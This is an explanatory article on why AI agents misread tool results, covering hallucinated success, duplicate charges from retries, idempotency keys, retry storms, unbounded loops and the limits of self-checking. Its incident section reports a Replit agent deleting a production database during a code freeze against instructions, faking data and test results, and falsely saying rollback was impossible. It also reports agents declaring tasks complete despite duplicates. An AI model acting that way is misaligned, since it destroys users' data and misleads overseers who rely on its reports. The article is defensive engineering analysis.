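# Retry amplification and hallucinated success in AI agents that check their own tool results

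## What an agent can and cannot learn from a tool call

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files, querying a database, sending email or charging a credit card. It does these things through tool calls, which are requests to read or change something outside the agent. After every call, the agent must judge from the reply whether the action took effect. Because replies can be missing, late or wrong, the agent can make two kinds of error. It may treat a failed or half-finished action as a success and build further work on it, or it may repeat an action that had already taken effect and, for example, charge a customer twice.

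### The reply and the effect

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model requests operations but does not run them itself. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a description and the form of its inputs. The model writes a structured call that names a tool and its arguments. The software around the model, known as the harness, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and either writes another call or stops. It sees the tool's description and result but never the code behind the tool.

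Even that result can leave out earlier attempts. *Advanced error handling*, from the payment company Stripe, explains that its client libraries can repeat a failed request automatically. One call in the model's conversation may therefore produce several network requests.

Suppose a user asks an agent to charge a customer $40 for an invoice. The harness sends the charge to a billing service, receives no reply within thirty seconds and returns a timeout error to the model. The model can't tell from this error whether the customer was charged. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which is the tool's reply, from the effect channel, which is what the call changes in the world. It writes the state of the world before a call as S, the state afterwards as S′ and the reply as r, and defines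 a tool as atomic if r faithfully encodes the change from S to S′. The paper argues that most agent frameworks assume tools are atomic, but that real services violate this assumption through timeouts, slow updates and half-completed operations.

An agent's final report can also differ from the result of its work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say "Your flight has been booked" at the end of a run, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

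### Five things that may have happened to the charge

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated billing, email, ticketing and similar services, and sorted what may have happened behind a reply into five hidden outcomes. The table applies them to the $40 charge. Its last column gives the customer's total if the agent resends the same request.

| Hidden outcome | Paid so far | Reply to the agent | What an immediate, up-to-date look at the records shows | Total after a plain repeat |
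|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed | $0 | Timeout | No charge | $40 |
| Executed, reply lost | $40 | Timeout | One charge | $80 |
| Still in flight | $0, later $40 | Timeout | No charge | $80 |
| Partly executed: card charged, invoice still marked unpaid | $40 | Timeout, or an apparent success | One charge, invoice open | $80 |
| Executed twice | $80 | Success | Two charges | $120, though nothing prompts a repeat |

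A charge that never ran, a charge whose reply was lost and a charge still in flight all produce the same timeout. Li calls such outcomes observation-equivalent, meaning that they produce the same replies with the same probability, and that every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result. In Li's tests the error messages matched byte for byte, so an agent could not tell the cases apart by reasoning about the message. The agents' behaviour was consistent with this. When Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the timed-out action had gone through, the agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for pairs of independent runs of the same situation.

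A charge request may still be in a queue or on a slow server when the agent stops waiting. If the charge takes effect after that, it is a late commit. An agent that checks the account before then finds no charge, just as it would if the request had been lost. Li set the delay at 90 seconds in most tests and let it vary between 40 seconds and two hours in a harsher version.

A partly executed charge is easier to detect, provided the agent checks both the card record and the invoice. It may not check them because, as Mansoor and colleagues point out, a service can return a success code after carrying out only some of the steps. Redelivery, in which the network delivers one request twice and the service carries out both copies, is even harder to detect. In Li's tests, it came with an ordinary success reply and no timeout.

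Like a timeout, a general server failure (error code 500) can leave the outcome of a call unclear. Stripe advises developers to treat this error as indeterminate because the operation may still have had side effects (lasting changes such as a charge or an email). But if Stripe rejects a request because of an invalid parameter before starting to execute it, no money has moved. Leach makes a similar distinction in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article on Stripe's engineering blog. A client can safely retry if it could not connect to the server, but if the connection broke midway, retrying may not be safe.

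Programmers faced this problem long before language models. Pat Helland described it in a 2012 essay for ACM Queue, *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*. Before a program sends a request, it is safe to assume that nobody has done the work. Once an answer arrives, the outcome is known. In between, the work may already be done, may be done soon or may never be done. Helland also warned against reading much into an acknowledgement, because the machine that confirms receipt may pass the work to another machine that never does it. If the billing service replies "accepted", it may only have forwarded the $40 charge to a card processor.

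### Sending the charge once, and only once

The one guarantee Helland would give about a message was that the network delivers it "zero or more times". Engineers have three names for what a system can promise on top of that. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, part of the guidance that Amazon's cloud division publishes for its customers, explains them from the side of the program making the request:

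- At most once: the agent sends the charge a single time and never repeats it. The customer pays $0 or $40.
- At least once: the agent keeps sending the charge until it receives a confirmation. The customer pays $40, or $80, or more.
- Exactly once: the customer pays $40, whatever the network does.

The documentation of Confluent, a company that works with the messaging system Kafka, uses the same names for message delivery. An agent that sends its charge only once has followed the at-most-once rule, but redelivery can still take $80 from the customer. The customer cares about the number of effects, and this is what Li counts. A run succeeds exactly once only if every required effect is in place at the end and none occurred more often than it should have at any point, so a double charge still counts as one even if the agent later refunds it.

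AWS describes at-most-once and at-least-once behaviour as relatively simple to build and exactly-once behaviour as hard. The usual way to achieve exactly-once behaviour is to combine repeated sending with an idempotent operation, which has the same effect whether a service carries it out once or many times. In Helland's examples, sweeping the floor is idempotent because a second sweep still leaves a clean floor, but withdrawing a billion dollars is not. Processing "withdrawal XYZ" for a billion dollars, if nobody has processed it yet, is idempotent because the label lets the bank recognise a repeat. Similarly, "mark this invoice as paid" is safe to repeat, but "charge this card $40" is not.

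An idempotency key turns Helland's label into a standard part of a request. The client, here the agent or its harness, generates a unique string and sends it with the charge. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the service saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns that result to any later request with the same key. Leach describes what happens on a retry after each kind of failure. If the first request never arrived, the service has no record of the key and charges the card. If the service failed midway, it resumes the work or starts again from a clean state. If only the reply was lost, the service sends the saved reply without charging the card again.

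The idempotency key also prevents a duplicate when the original request commits late, because the original and the retry carry the same key and the service lets only one of them take effect. If a single request is delivered twice, the key prevents a duplicate only if the agent attached it to the first attempt, because the agent gets no warning that would prompt a second attempt.

The protection works only if repeats use the same key and the same details. An agent that creates a new key for its second attempt is in effect requesting a second charge. Keys also expire. In the older version of its interface, Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which a request with the old key can charge the card again. If a charge is still unresolved at that point, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one, and recommends finding out what happened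 by other means.

### Looking the charge up

An agent can also use a read-back, a query made after an action to see whether it took effect. For example, the agent can ask the billing service for the customer's recent charges and look for one of $40.

Many services answer such queries from copies of their data that lag behind the original. Engineers call this eventual consistency. The copies agree in the end, but until then a query may miss a change that has already happened. As Li defines it, a query at time t with a lag of λ shows only the effects that took hold before t − λ. Suppose the list of charges lags by two minutes and the $40 charge goes through at 12:00:05. An agent that queries the list at 12:01:00 sees the account as it stood at 11:59:00, before the charge. In Li's simulated services, search for sent email lagged by 120 seconds and the list of posts on one social network by 180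 seconds.

A "not found" reply is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it looks. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests this situation, in which a request times out and a follow-up query finds nothing. The original request may have ended without effect, may still be running and about to take effect, or may have taken effect without showing up yet. Repeating the request without an idempotency key creates a duplicate in the last two cases, while not repeating it leaves the action undone in the first.

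Liu and colleagues derive a rule for when a repeat is justified. Either a valid key must protect it, or the evidence must establish that the first attempt has ended, has left no effect and cannot take effect later. A "not found" from a lagging list satisfies neither condition. They score justification separately from the result, because an unjustified repeat still turns out well if the first attempt happened to fail. An evaluator who looked only at the customer's account would count such a repeat as good judgement.

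### Two wrong beliefs about one account

In a hallucinated success, the agent acts as though the customer has paid $40 and the invoice is closed, when the customer has paid nothing or the invoice is still open. It sends a receipt and closes the ticket. If it also tells the user that the task is done when the recorded state shows otherwise, the error becomes a false success. If the agent fails and reports the failure, that is an honest failure, and the user can still act.

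An agent that repeats a call needlessly acts as though the customer has paid nothing, when the $40 has already gone through or is about to. Retry amplification is the resulting growth in harm or load. Its mildest form is one extra charge, but recorded incidents show that both errors can spread further.

Hallucinated success, the overly trusting error, and retry amplification, the overly suspicious one, both consist of a wrong belief about the state of the world. "Belief" here means only the state of affairs on which the agent acts. After an ambiguous reply, the correct belief is that the outcome is unknown. An agent errs when it adopts a definite answer that the evidence does not support, or acts as though it had one.

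Agents tend to repeat a call when they can see that it failed, and hallucinated success is more likely when the fault is silent. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) observes that an agent can see a timeout and work around it, whereas a stored error page or a negative price may arrive in the expected format, and the agent then takes it for fact.

One run can contain both errors. An agent retries the $40 card charge after a timeout, receives a success reply and reports a completed $40 charge, but the account was charged $80. Of the 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent marked the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

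### What it means for an agent to check

Developers often ask an agent to check its own tool results, and the phrase covers three different activities.

By rereading the reply, the agent can catch details it overlooked, such as an error code or a result with two rows where the task called for three. It cannot learn what happened to the timed-out charge this way, because the text is unchanged and fits several outcomes equally well.

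An agent that is unsure whether a call worked can rerun it. If the call only reads something, such as a price, a second attempt gives a fresh answer at no risk. If the call changes something, rerunning it alters the state the agent is trying to check. When a second $40 charge returns success, the agent learns that the second charge worked, but not whether the first did. If both calls use the same idempotency key, the service may answer the second with the stored result of the first, so the repeat works as a lookup. The agent may still learn little, because the stored result can be an error. The older version of Stripe's API also stores server errors, so a repeat with the same key returns the same error even if Stripe has since resolved the charge. The key protects the customer from a double charge, but the agent still does not know whether the customer was charged at all.

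The agent can also query the state, which is the only way to get new evidence about the original action apart from repeating the call with the same key. Mansoor and colleagues set three conditions for the query. It must change nothing, so the agent can repeat it freely. It must test everything the action was supposed to achieve, since a check that only confirms an invoice row exists will pass a row with the wrong amount. And it must be able to return "unknown" as well as "true" and "false", because a list that is slow to update cannot always support a definite answer. The agent also has to distinguish its own charge from others, because a $40 payment on the account may date from last month. Stripe suggests attaching a local identifier to each new object for this purpose.

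### Where the safeguard belongs

Researchers and engineers differ on where to put the main defence against these errors. Some rely on the model, expecting a capable one with clear instructions to query the state before it repeats an action or reports success. Others put the check in the harness, which should establish what happened before it allows any repeat, whatever the model decides. A third group relies on the tool contract, which is what a tool promises about repeats, delays and ways to look up a result, and would have every tool make repeated actions harmless. A fourth group thinks people should judge success from records that the agent does not write, such as an effect ledger, which lists every side effect that occurred and is kept out of the agent's reach.

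Three factual questions are in dispute. The first is whether reading the state back can prevent duplicate actions. Li proves that it cannot always do so when nobody knows how long a request may stay in flight. The second is whether false success comes from the model or from what the tool returns to it. The third is whether another model or a simple classifier can detect when an agent reports a success that never happened.

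## How one misread result or needless retry grows into large damage

A misread result may do no harm at first, but each later action the agent bases on it can wrongly change another file or record. Needless retries can multiply when several layers of software each repeat the same request, and when many agents repeat their requests at the same time.

### The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

Anuraag Gupta used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to reorganise a folder of coding experiments and lost the files. He described the loss in a post titled *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and not a developer. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the loss to July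 21, 2025.

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was in and to move the existing files into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), a copy of a WinBuzzer article, sets out what Gupta believes happened next:

1. The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files there.
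2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed and no folder appeared, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
3. It told Windows to move the files to the missing folder. Windows found no folder of that name, so it treated the name as a new name for each file.
4. Windows gave the first file this name, then gave the second file the same name and overwrote the first. This continued until only the last file was left.
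5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes. The agent tried to bring the files back from a folder that had never existed.

A single failed command would have led to the loss of nine files from a folder of ten this way. Each later command would have made sense if the folder that the failed command was supposed to create had existed.

This sequence is a reconstruction by Gupta and the model, and how the files disappeared remains uncertain. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and that AI had helped him with the analysis. The agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". Several readers disputed the overwriting in a discussion of the post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, which is mirrored on the site frontpage. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single file name and stops with an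 error. Another pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and that the session's output showed no such file. Readers also suspected that `mkdir` had failed because the new folder was outside the area the agent could access.

It is clearer that the agent moved the files without confirming that their destination existed. According to dev.ua's *I have completely and catastrophically failed you*, Gupta thought the agent should have listed the folder's contents after every command that changed the disk. A read-back is easier here than for a credit card charge, because a folder on the user's own computer normally shows up at once. But the agent claimed in its last message that it could not search outside the project folder, and the destination was outside it. If the same restriction would have blocked a read-back, the agent should have treated the destination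 as unknown and stopped before moving anything.

In Gupta's account, retries played no part in the loss, so backoff or a limit on attempts would not have prevented it. Each move acted on a different file, and retrying `mkdir` would have done no harm.

### Destructive incidents with other causes

The same month, an agent from the coding service Replit reportedly deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) covers the case, and Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* reproduces a longer account from Ars Technica. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, and held 1,206 executive records and data on nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

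When Lemkin questioned the agent, it gave "panicking in response to empty queries" as its reason for deleting the database. If that is accurate, the agent misread an empty result as a sign of damage and tried to repair it. But a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. The permissions failure is more certain, since the agent could still delete a production database during a freeze. Ars Technica's account of the deletion describes no retry.

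Lemkin also accused the agent of reporting false success by covering up bugs with fake data and false test results. After the deletion, the agent told him that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier copy, but he tried a rollback and it worked. A false report of failure can also do damage, because a user who believed the agent would have abandoned recoverable data.

Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes two further cases from 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the files in users' home directories. In one, the permission system did not detect that a command would expand to cover far more than it appeared to. In the other, reported on November 28, the agent had mistakenly created a folder named "~" and later tried to remove it. The command line reads an unquoted "~" as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead.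 The agent made this mistake before it had any result to misread, and it did the damage without repeating the command.

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed a developer named Grigorev about his mistakes with an AI coding agent. He hoped that other people would "incorporate the safeguards into their workflow". Claude Code lets users require approval before particular actions, but Fortune notes that some coders let it decide more for itself to save time. Grigorev's advice is a reason for tighter permissions, but it does not establish that the agent misread a result or repeated an action. Amazon held a "deep dive" meeting that month after a series of website outages. The outages alone do not show that an agent or a retry caused them.

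The Gemini, Replit and home-directory cases provide some evidence that misread results are dangerous, and a good deal of evidence that excessive permissions are. They provide no evidence for retry amplification, which is supported by simulations, load tests, code analysis and simple arithmetic.

### How repeats multiply

A tool call often passes through several layers of software, each of which may have its own retry rule. Suppose the billing service is down and an agent tries to charge a customer $40. The client library, the code that sends requests to the service, makes four attempts and then returns an error to the harness. The harness runs the library four times, which makes 16 requests, and then returns an error to the model. If the model calls the tool four times in total, the service receives 64 requests for one charge.

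If each of L layers allows a attempts, one request can turn into a^L requests, here 4³ = 64. If the layers allow different numbers of attempts, the worst case is the product of those numbers. Three attempts at each of three layers can produce 27 requests. Three attempts is a realistic setting for a client library. OpenAI's Python library, for example, resends a timed-out request twice by default, for a total of three.

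The worst case occurs only if every attempt fails or appears to fail. Let f be the probability that any one attempt fails, and suppose that attempts are independent and that all layers stop at the first success. With a maximum of N attempts, the average number of requests is (1 − f^N)/(1 − f). For N = 64, this gives:

- 1.1 requests if one attempt in ten fails
- 10 requests if nine in ten fail
- 64 requests if all of them fail.

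Stacked retries therefore add little traffic on an ordinary day but make up most of the traffic during an outage, when the service can least handle it. If two of the three layers stop retrying, the worst case drops from 64 requests to four.

The cost of duplicate charges depends on how the idempotency key is created. Suppose the service carries out every request but the replies keep getting lost. Without keys, the customer pays 64 charges of $40, or $2,560. If the client library makes a new key each time the harness runs it, there are 16 keys and the customer pays $640. If the harness makes one key for each call by the model, there are four keys and the customer pays $160. The total stays at $40 only if the key belongs to the invoice and every layer reuses it.

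Small risks also add up when one agent makes many calls. Let p be the probability that an agent duplicates a write after an ambiguous outcome. (A write is a call that changes something.) The agent avoids a duplicate in one such case with probability 1 − p, and in all of n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one duplicate is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Ambiguous writes (n) | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
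|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If an agent handles 1,000 charges a month and 2% time out, it has 20 charges that may or may not have gone through. If each of those has a 5% chance of being duplicated, the chance of at least one double charge that month is 64%. Bringing that below 1% would require reducing the chance of duplication to about 0.05% per timeout, or one duplicate in 2,000 timeouts.

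Independence is a strong assumption, because timeouts tend to cluster. If one outage causes all 20 and the agent treats them all alike, there is a 5% chance that all 20 customers pay twice and a 95% chance that none do. The average is still one extra charge a month, so a team that watches only the average would miss the difference between an occasional duplicate charge and a rare mass failure.

### Retry storms

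In a retry storm, many clients repeat their requests at the same time and keep a struggling service overloaded. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, ran into one while testing a gateway, software that passes agents' requests to several language model providers. They ran 100 agents in parallel against a simulated provider. When the provider returned a server error, all 100 waited for the same fixed interval and retried together. Each wave exceeded the provider's rate limit, so most of its requests failed and the agents retried in another wave. A quarter of the requests never succeeded, even though the original fault was brief.

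Pandey and Singh recommend two remedies. The first is exponential backoff with jitter, in which each agent waits longer after every failure, for example one second, then two, then four, plus a random amount (the jitter) so that the agents don't all retry at the same time. If 100 agents spread their next attempts at random over eight seconds, the provider receives about 12 requests a second instead of 100 at once. The second is a circuit breaker, a rule in the gateway that stops forwarding requests to a failing provider and immediately returns an error. Pandey and Singh work for a vendor, Metriqual, and tested with a mock provider, but the mechanism has long been known in distributed systems, and they published a script that reproduces it.

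Retries can keep a service down even when they do not arrive in waves. Zhang and Wang (2026) studied this in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* using vLLM, a program that runs language models and answers calls to them. An agent makes such a call before every step. In the main experiment, the researchers sent calls at 0.6 times the server's capacity, raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned it to 0.6. Each client abandoned a call after 120 seconds and, with retries on, resent it up to three times.

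During the surge, the excess load is 1.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, which leaves a backlog of about 182 seconds of work at full speed. Afterwards, new calls use 60% of capacity, so the server should clear the backlog with the other 40% in about 455 seconds. Without retries, service returned after 480 to 540 seconds, roughly as predicted. But if every call times out and makes four attempts, the load is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times capacity, and the backlog never clears. As expected, with retries on and no other control, none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer in time on any of the three models tested.

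Cancelling the server's work when a client gave up did not restore service on its own in any run with retries. Clients received answers to only 12–38% of the calls that arrived after the surge. Zhang and Wang traced the reason on one model. The wait in the queue was about as long as clients would wait before giving up, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its own deadline. The server started on it, the client gave up, and the call went to the back of the queue again. Of the prompt text the server processed, 79–85% belonged to work it later abandoned.

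Two other controls restored service on all three models with cancellation switched off. A retry budget refuses retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts over the past minute, which holds the load to about 0.66 times capacity at the normal arrival rate. The server recovers, but many calls from the surge never receive an answer. Coalescing attaches a retry to the work already under way for the same call. It answered every call from the surge onwards, though some late. It stopped working when the server cancelled abandoned work immediately, because retries then had nothing to join, but delaying cancellation by ten seconds fixed this.

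These tests used synthetic traffic on a single graphics processor and ran most settings only a few times, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. The reasons for choosing one control over the other probably still apply. A retry budget suits work that an agent can drop or postpone. Coalescing is better when the agent cannot continue without an answer. Like an idempotency key, it gives a repeated request the result of the original.

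Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers protect the service from load but don't prevent a customer from being charged twice. A 10% retry budget on 1,000 charges still allows 100 repeats, and any of them can duplicate a charge if it carries no valid idempotency key. These controls also fail if the model ignores them. A model may treat an immediate refusal from a circuit breaker as another failed tool call and call the tool again. In Zhang and Wang's tests, a refused client received an estimate of how long to wait and waited that long. An agent's harness would have to enforce the same wait.

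### What a failed attempt leaves in the context

When an agent fails a task and retries, the failed attempt usually stays in its context, the text the model reads before each step. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes that this raises the error rate of the next attempt, because the model reads its earlier wrong outputs and faulty reasoning as part of the task. Yang calls this effect context contamination and gives a simple model of it.

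A task is a chain of T tool calls, and an attempt succeeds only if all of them succeed. In the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀. In every later attempt, each call fails with a higher probability, ε₁. The chances that a whole attempt succeeds are therefore:

- p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T for the first attempt
- p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T for each later attempt.

An agent that fails K times in a row has failed one clean attempt and K − 1 contaminated ones. Its chance of success within K attempts is 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1). If the harness clears the context before each retry, every attempt is clean and the chance becomes 1 − (1 − p₀)^K. Because p₁ is smaller than p₀, clearing the context always helps in this model once there are at least two attempts. (Yang's printed proof reverses that inequality at one point, but the result follows directly from the two formulas.)

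Yang applies the model to Verdent's coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agent solved 76.1% of the problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts in the same context. Three independent attempts, each with a 76.1% success rate, would have solved 98.6%. To produce the observed 81.2%, contaminated attempts must succeed only 11.3% of the time. If a task takes eight steps, the error rate per step rises about sevenfold in these attempts, from 3.4% to 23.9%. According to the model, clearing the context would solve 21% more problems with the same number of attempts.

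This is weak evidence for contamination. Yang chose p₁ so that the model would yield 81.2%, so the close fit is automatic. The 21% gain is a prediction that Yang did not test by running the agent with a cleared context. A simpler explanation is that the agent cannot solve 18.8% of the problems, and so would stop at 81.2% however often it started afresh.

Yang's comparison with two other agents makes this explanation more plausible. USEagent and OpenHands each made five attempts, starting fresh each time. If the attempts had been independent, USEagent's success rate would have risen from 33.2% to 86.7%, but it reached 49.5%. OpenHands rose from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with a predicted 79.0%. Both fell further below the prediction than Verdent's agent did, even though they had no earlier attempt in their context. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in difficulty between tasks, which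 the prediction leaves out, and the same differences could account for some or all of Verdent's gap. A proper test would give one agent the same failed problems twice, once with the failed attempt in its context and once without.

Agents sometimes keep repeating an error even after a tool reports it. In *Incident Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes how Gemini CLI repeatedly left a required file path out of its tool calls. Each time, the tool rejected the call and named the missing field, and the agent acknowledged the mistake, planned a correction and then made the same faulty call. This is consistent with contamination, but the user blamed the way the model generates structured text, and one report is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The loop probably wasted time and money without changing any files, because the tool rejected the calls.

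Clearing the context is itself risky when the failed attempt may have changed something. The model covers only whether an attempt succeeds and leaves out side effects from earlier attempts. That is reasonable for a coding test in which the harness can restore the original files, but it is unsafe for the $40 charge. An agent that starts with an empty context no longer knows that it has already sent a charge with an unknown outcome, so it may create a new key and charge the customer again. A safer restart would remove the failed reasoning but keep a list of the writes already sent, with their keys and whatever the agent knows about their results.

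### Loops without a limit

Each layer described so far stops after a fixed number of attempts, but some agents have no such limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which a program can keep calling a model, a tool or another agent with no guarantee that it will stop. They built a program that reads source code, traces the paths that can lead from a step back to itself, and checks whether each path has a firm limit. A loop that ends only when the model signals that it is finished does not count as firmly limited.

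The researchers applied their program to 6,549 public projects. It flagged 74 possible loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The confirmed cases divide as follows:

| Type of loop | Confirmed cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Chats between agents without a limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
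| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Loops through delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 | 4 |

Retries are the largest group but make up only a quarter of the cases. In the LiteRAG project, for example, a planner asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts, time or cost. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA contains a tool-call loop. When the model returns neither a tool call nor usable text, the code adds a message telling the model to give a real answer and sends the longer conversation back.

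Each round costs more than the last because the model rereads the whole conversation, which keeps growing. Suppose the conversation starts at 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and gains 1,000 per round. After k rounds, the model has read 10,000k + 1,000 × k(k − 1)/2 tokens in total. That is about 1.7 million after 50 rounds and almost 6 million after 100, so doubling the rounds more than triples the cost, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

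The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined. This share doesn't measure how often agents run out of control, because Hou and colleagues confirmed the loops by reading code and did not count actual runaway runs. It also excludes cases where an agent stays within the program's rules but makes no progress, because the search covered only faults visible in the source code. Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up the bill for model calls and 19 could fill the model's context. Hou and colleagues also name repeated side effects as a possible harm, but they did not count how many loops could cause them.

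Most agent frameworks can limit the number of steps, but developers sometimes leave the limit out, switch it off or attach it to the wrong part of the program. For example, if an inner agent is limited to ten steps but an outer loop can start it five times, the agent can still take 50 steps. To cap the damage from one request, the harness needs a single count of attempts that covers every layer and carries over when the agent restarts.

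## First view: a capable model can check its own work

A limit on attempts can end a loop, but it can't determine whether an agent should resend a $40 charge that timed out. One view is that the model should decide, and that a capable model with clear instructions will usually decide well.

### What the model can do that a fixed rule cannot

When the billing service fails to reply, the harness detects a timeout. The model's context also holds the user's request, the invoice and every earlier step. If an email in that context shows that the customer has since paid by bank transfer, the model should not retry the charge, but a retry rule written in advance would not take the email into account.

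Besides retrying or giving up, the model can query the account, wait for a slow list to update, ask the user, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown. The best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Two recent papers on agent design make the model responsible for checking its own work. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness for agents that operate a desktop computer. After each successful click or keystroke, the harness waits briefly, takes a screenshot of the window and returns the image with its reply. A tick in the reply means only that the harness carried out the action, and the model must judge from the image whether the action had the intended effect. *Work Agents* (2026) says that an agent unsure about an earlier operation must inspect the current state before it keeps, repairs or repeats the work.

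Relying on the model also has a practical advantage, since a better model can improve how an agent handles all its tools without any change to the tools. There is some evidence of this in Li's tests, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra duplicated late-committing actions less than half as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Self-correction needs new information

*Reflexion* (2023) was an early attempt to make agents learn from their failures. After each try, the agent receives a score or a pass-or-fail signal from its environment, writes a reflection on it, and reads that reflection before trying again. Over 12 rounds, this raised the success rate on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, to 22 percentage points above that of strong alternatives. It also improved results by 20% on a set of factual questions and by up to 11% on programming problems.

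In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied whether models can correct their own answers without being told if they were right. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. In one version, they used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With this method, GPT-3.5's score on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

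Without that help, reviewing lowered accuracy. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer to a mathematics problem, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues list Reflexion among the methods whose reported gains on reasoning tasks depended on access to correct answers.

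Debate among several copies of GPT-3.5 was less accurate on the mathematics problems than a simple majority vote among separate responses. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and the vote scored 88.2%.

These models are three years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the distinction between reviewing an answer and getting new information about it still matters.

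### How many of their own errors agents catch

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can get new information by running commands. They gave ten models 89 command-line tasks, three times each. For each run, they found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the official test on it. This let them compare the agent's own check with the true result.

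The agents checked their first solution 99.5% of the time, although the harness did not tell them to. The checks were much less reliable than that figure suggests:

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Solutions that passed the agent's check and were right | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
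| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Average of ten models | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time on average. When a solution passed, it was right only slightly more than half the time. Of 1,000 first solutions, about 319 are right and 681 are wrong. About 90% of the right solutions pass (288), as do about 39% of the wrong ones (263), so about 52% of the solutions that pass are right, close to the measured average. A solution that passes GPT-5.5's check is more likely to be right than one that passes Qwen3.5-9B's, mainly because GPT-5.5 gets more solutions right on the first attempt.

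GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its own errors than Qwen3.5-9B did. One likely reason is that a strong model's remaining errors are harder to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check mathematical arguments, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at identifying errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two.

The detection rates cover only the first round of checks, before the agent changes anything in response, so they understate what checking achieves over a whole run. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose 29 points between its first solution and its last, but errors it detected in the first round and then repaired account for only about 19 of those points. Later rounds probably account for most of the rest.

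These results support a modest version of the view. Agents check without being told, and the work they do after a first solution makes them much more accurate. But an agent saying "I checked and it works" is not strong evidence that it does. Programs are also only loosely comparable to the $40 charge. A program can be wrong in more ways, but an agent can test it repeatedly and see the result at once.

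### When the check shares the error

A model may miss its own error because whatever caused the error also affects the check. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, with the source of each answer hidden. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis controlled for how lenient each judge was and how easy each error was to accept.

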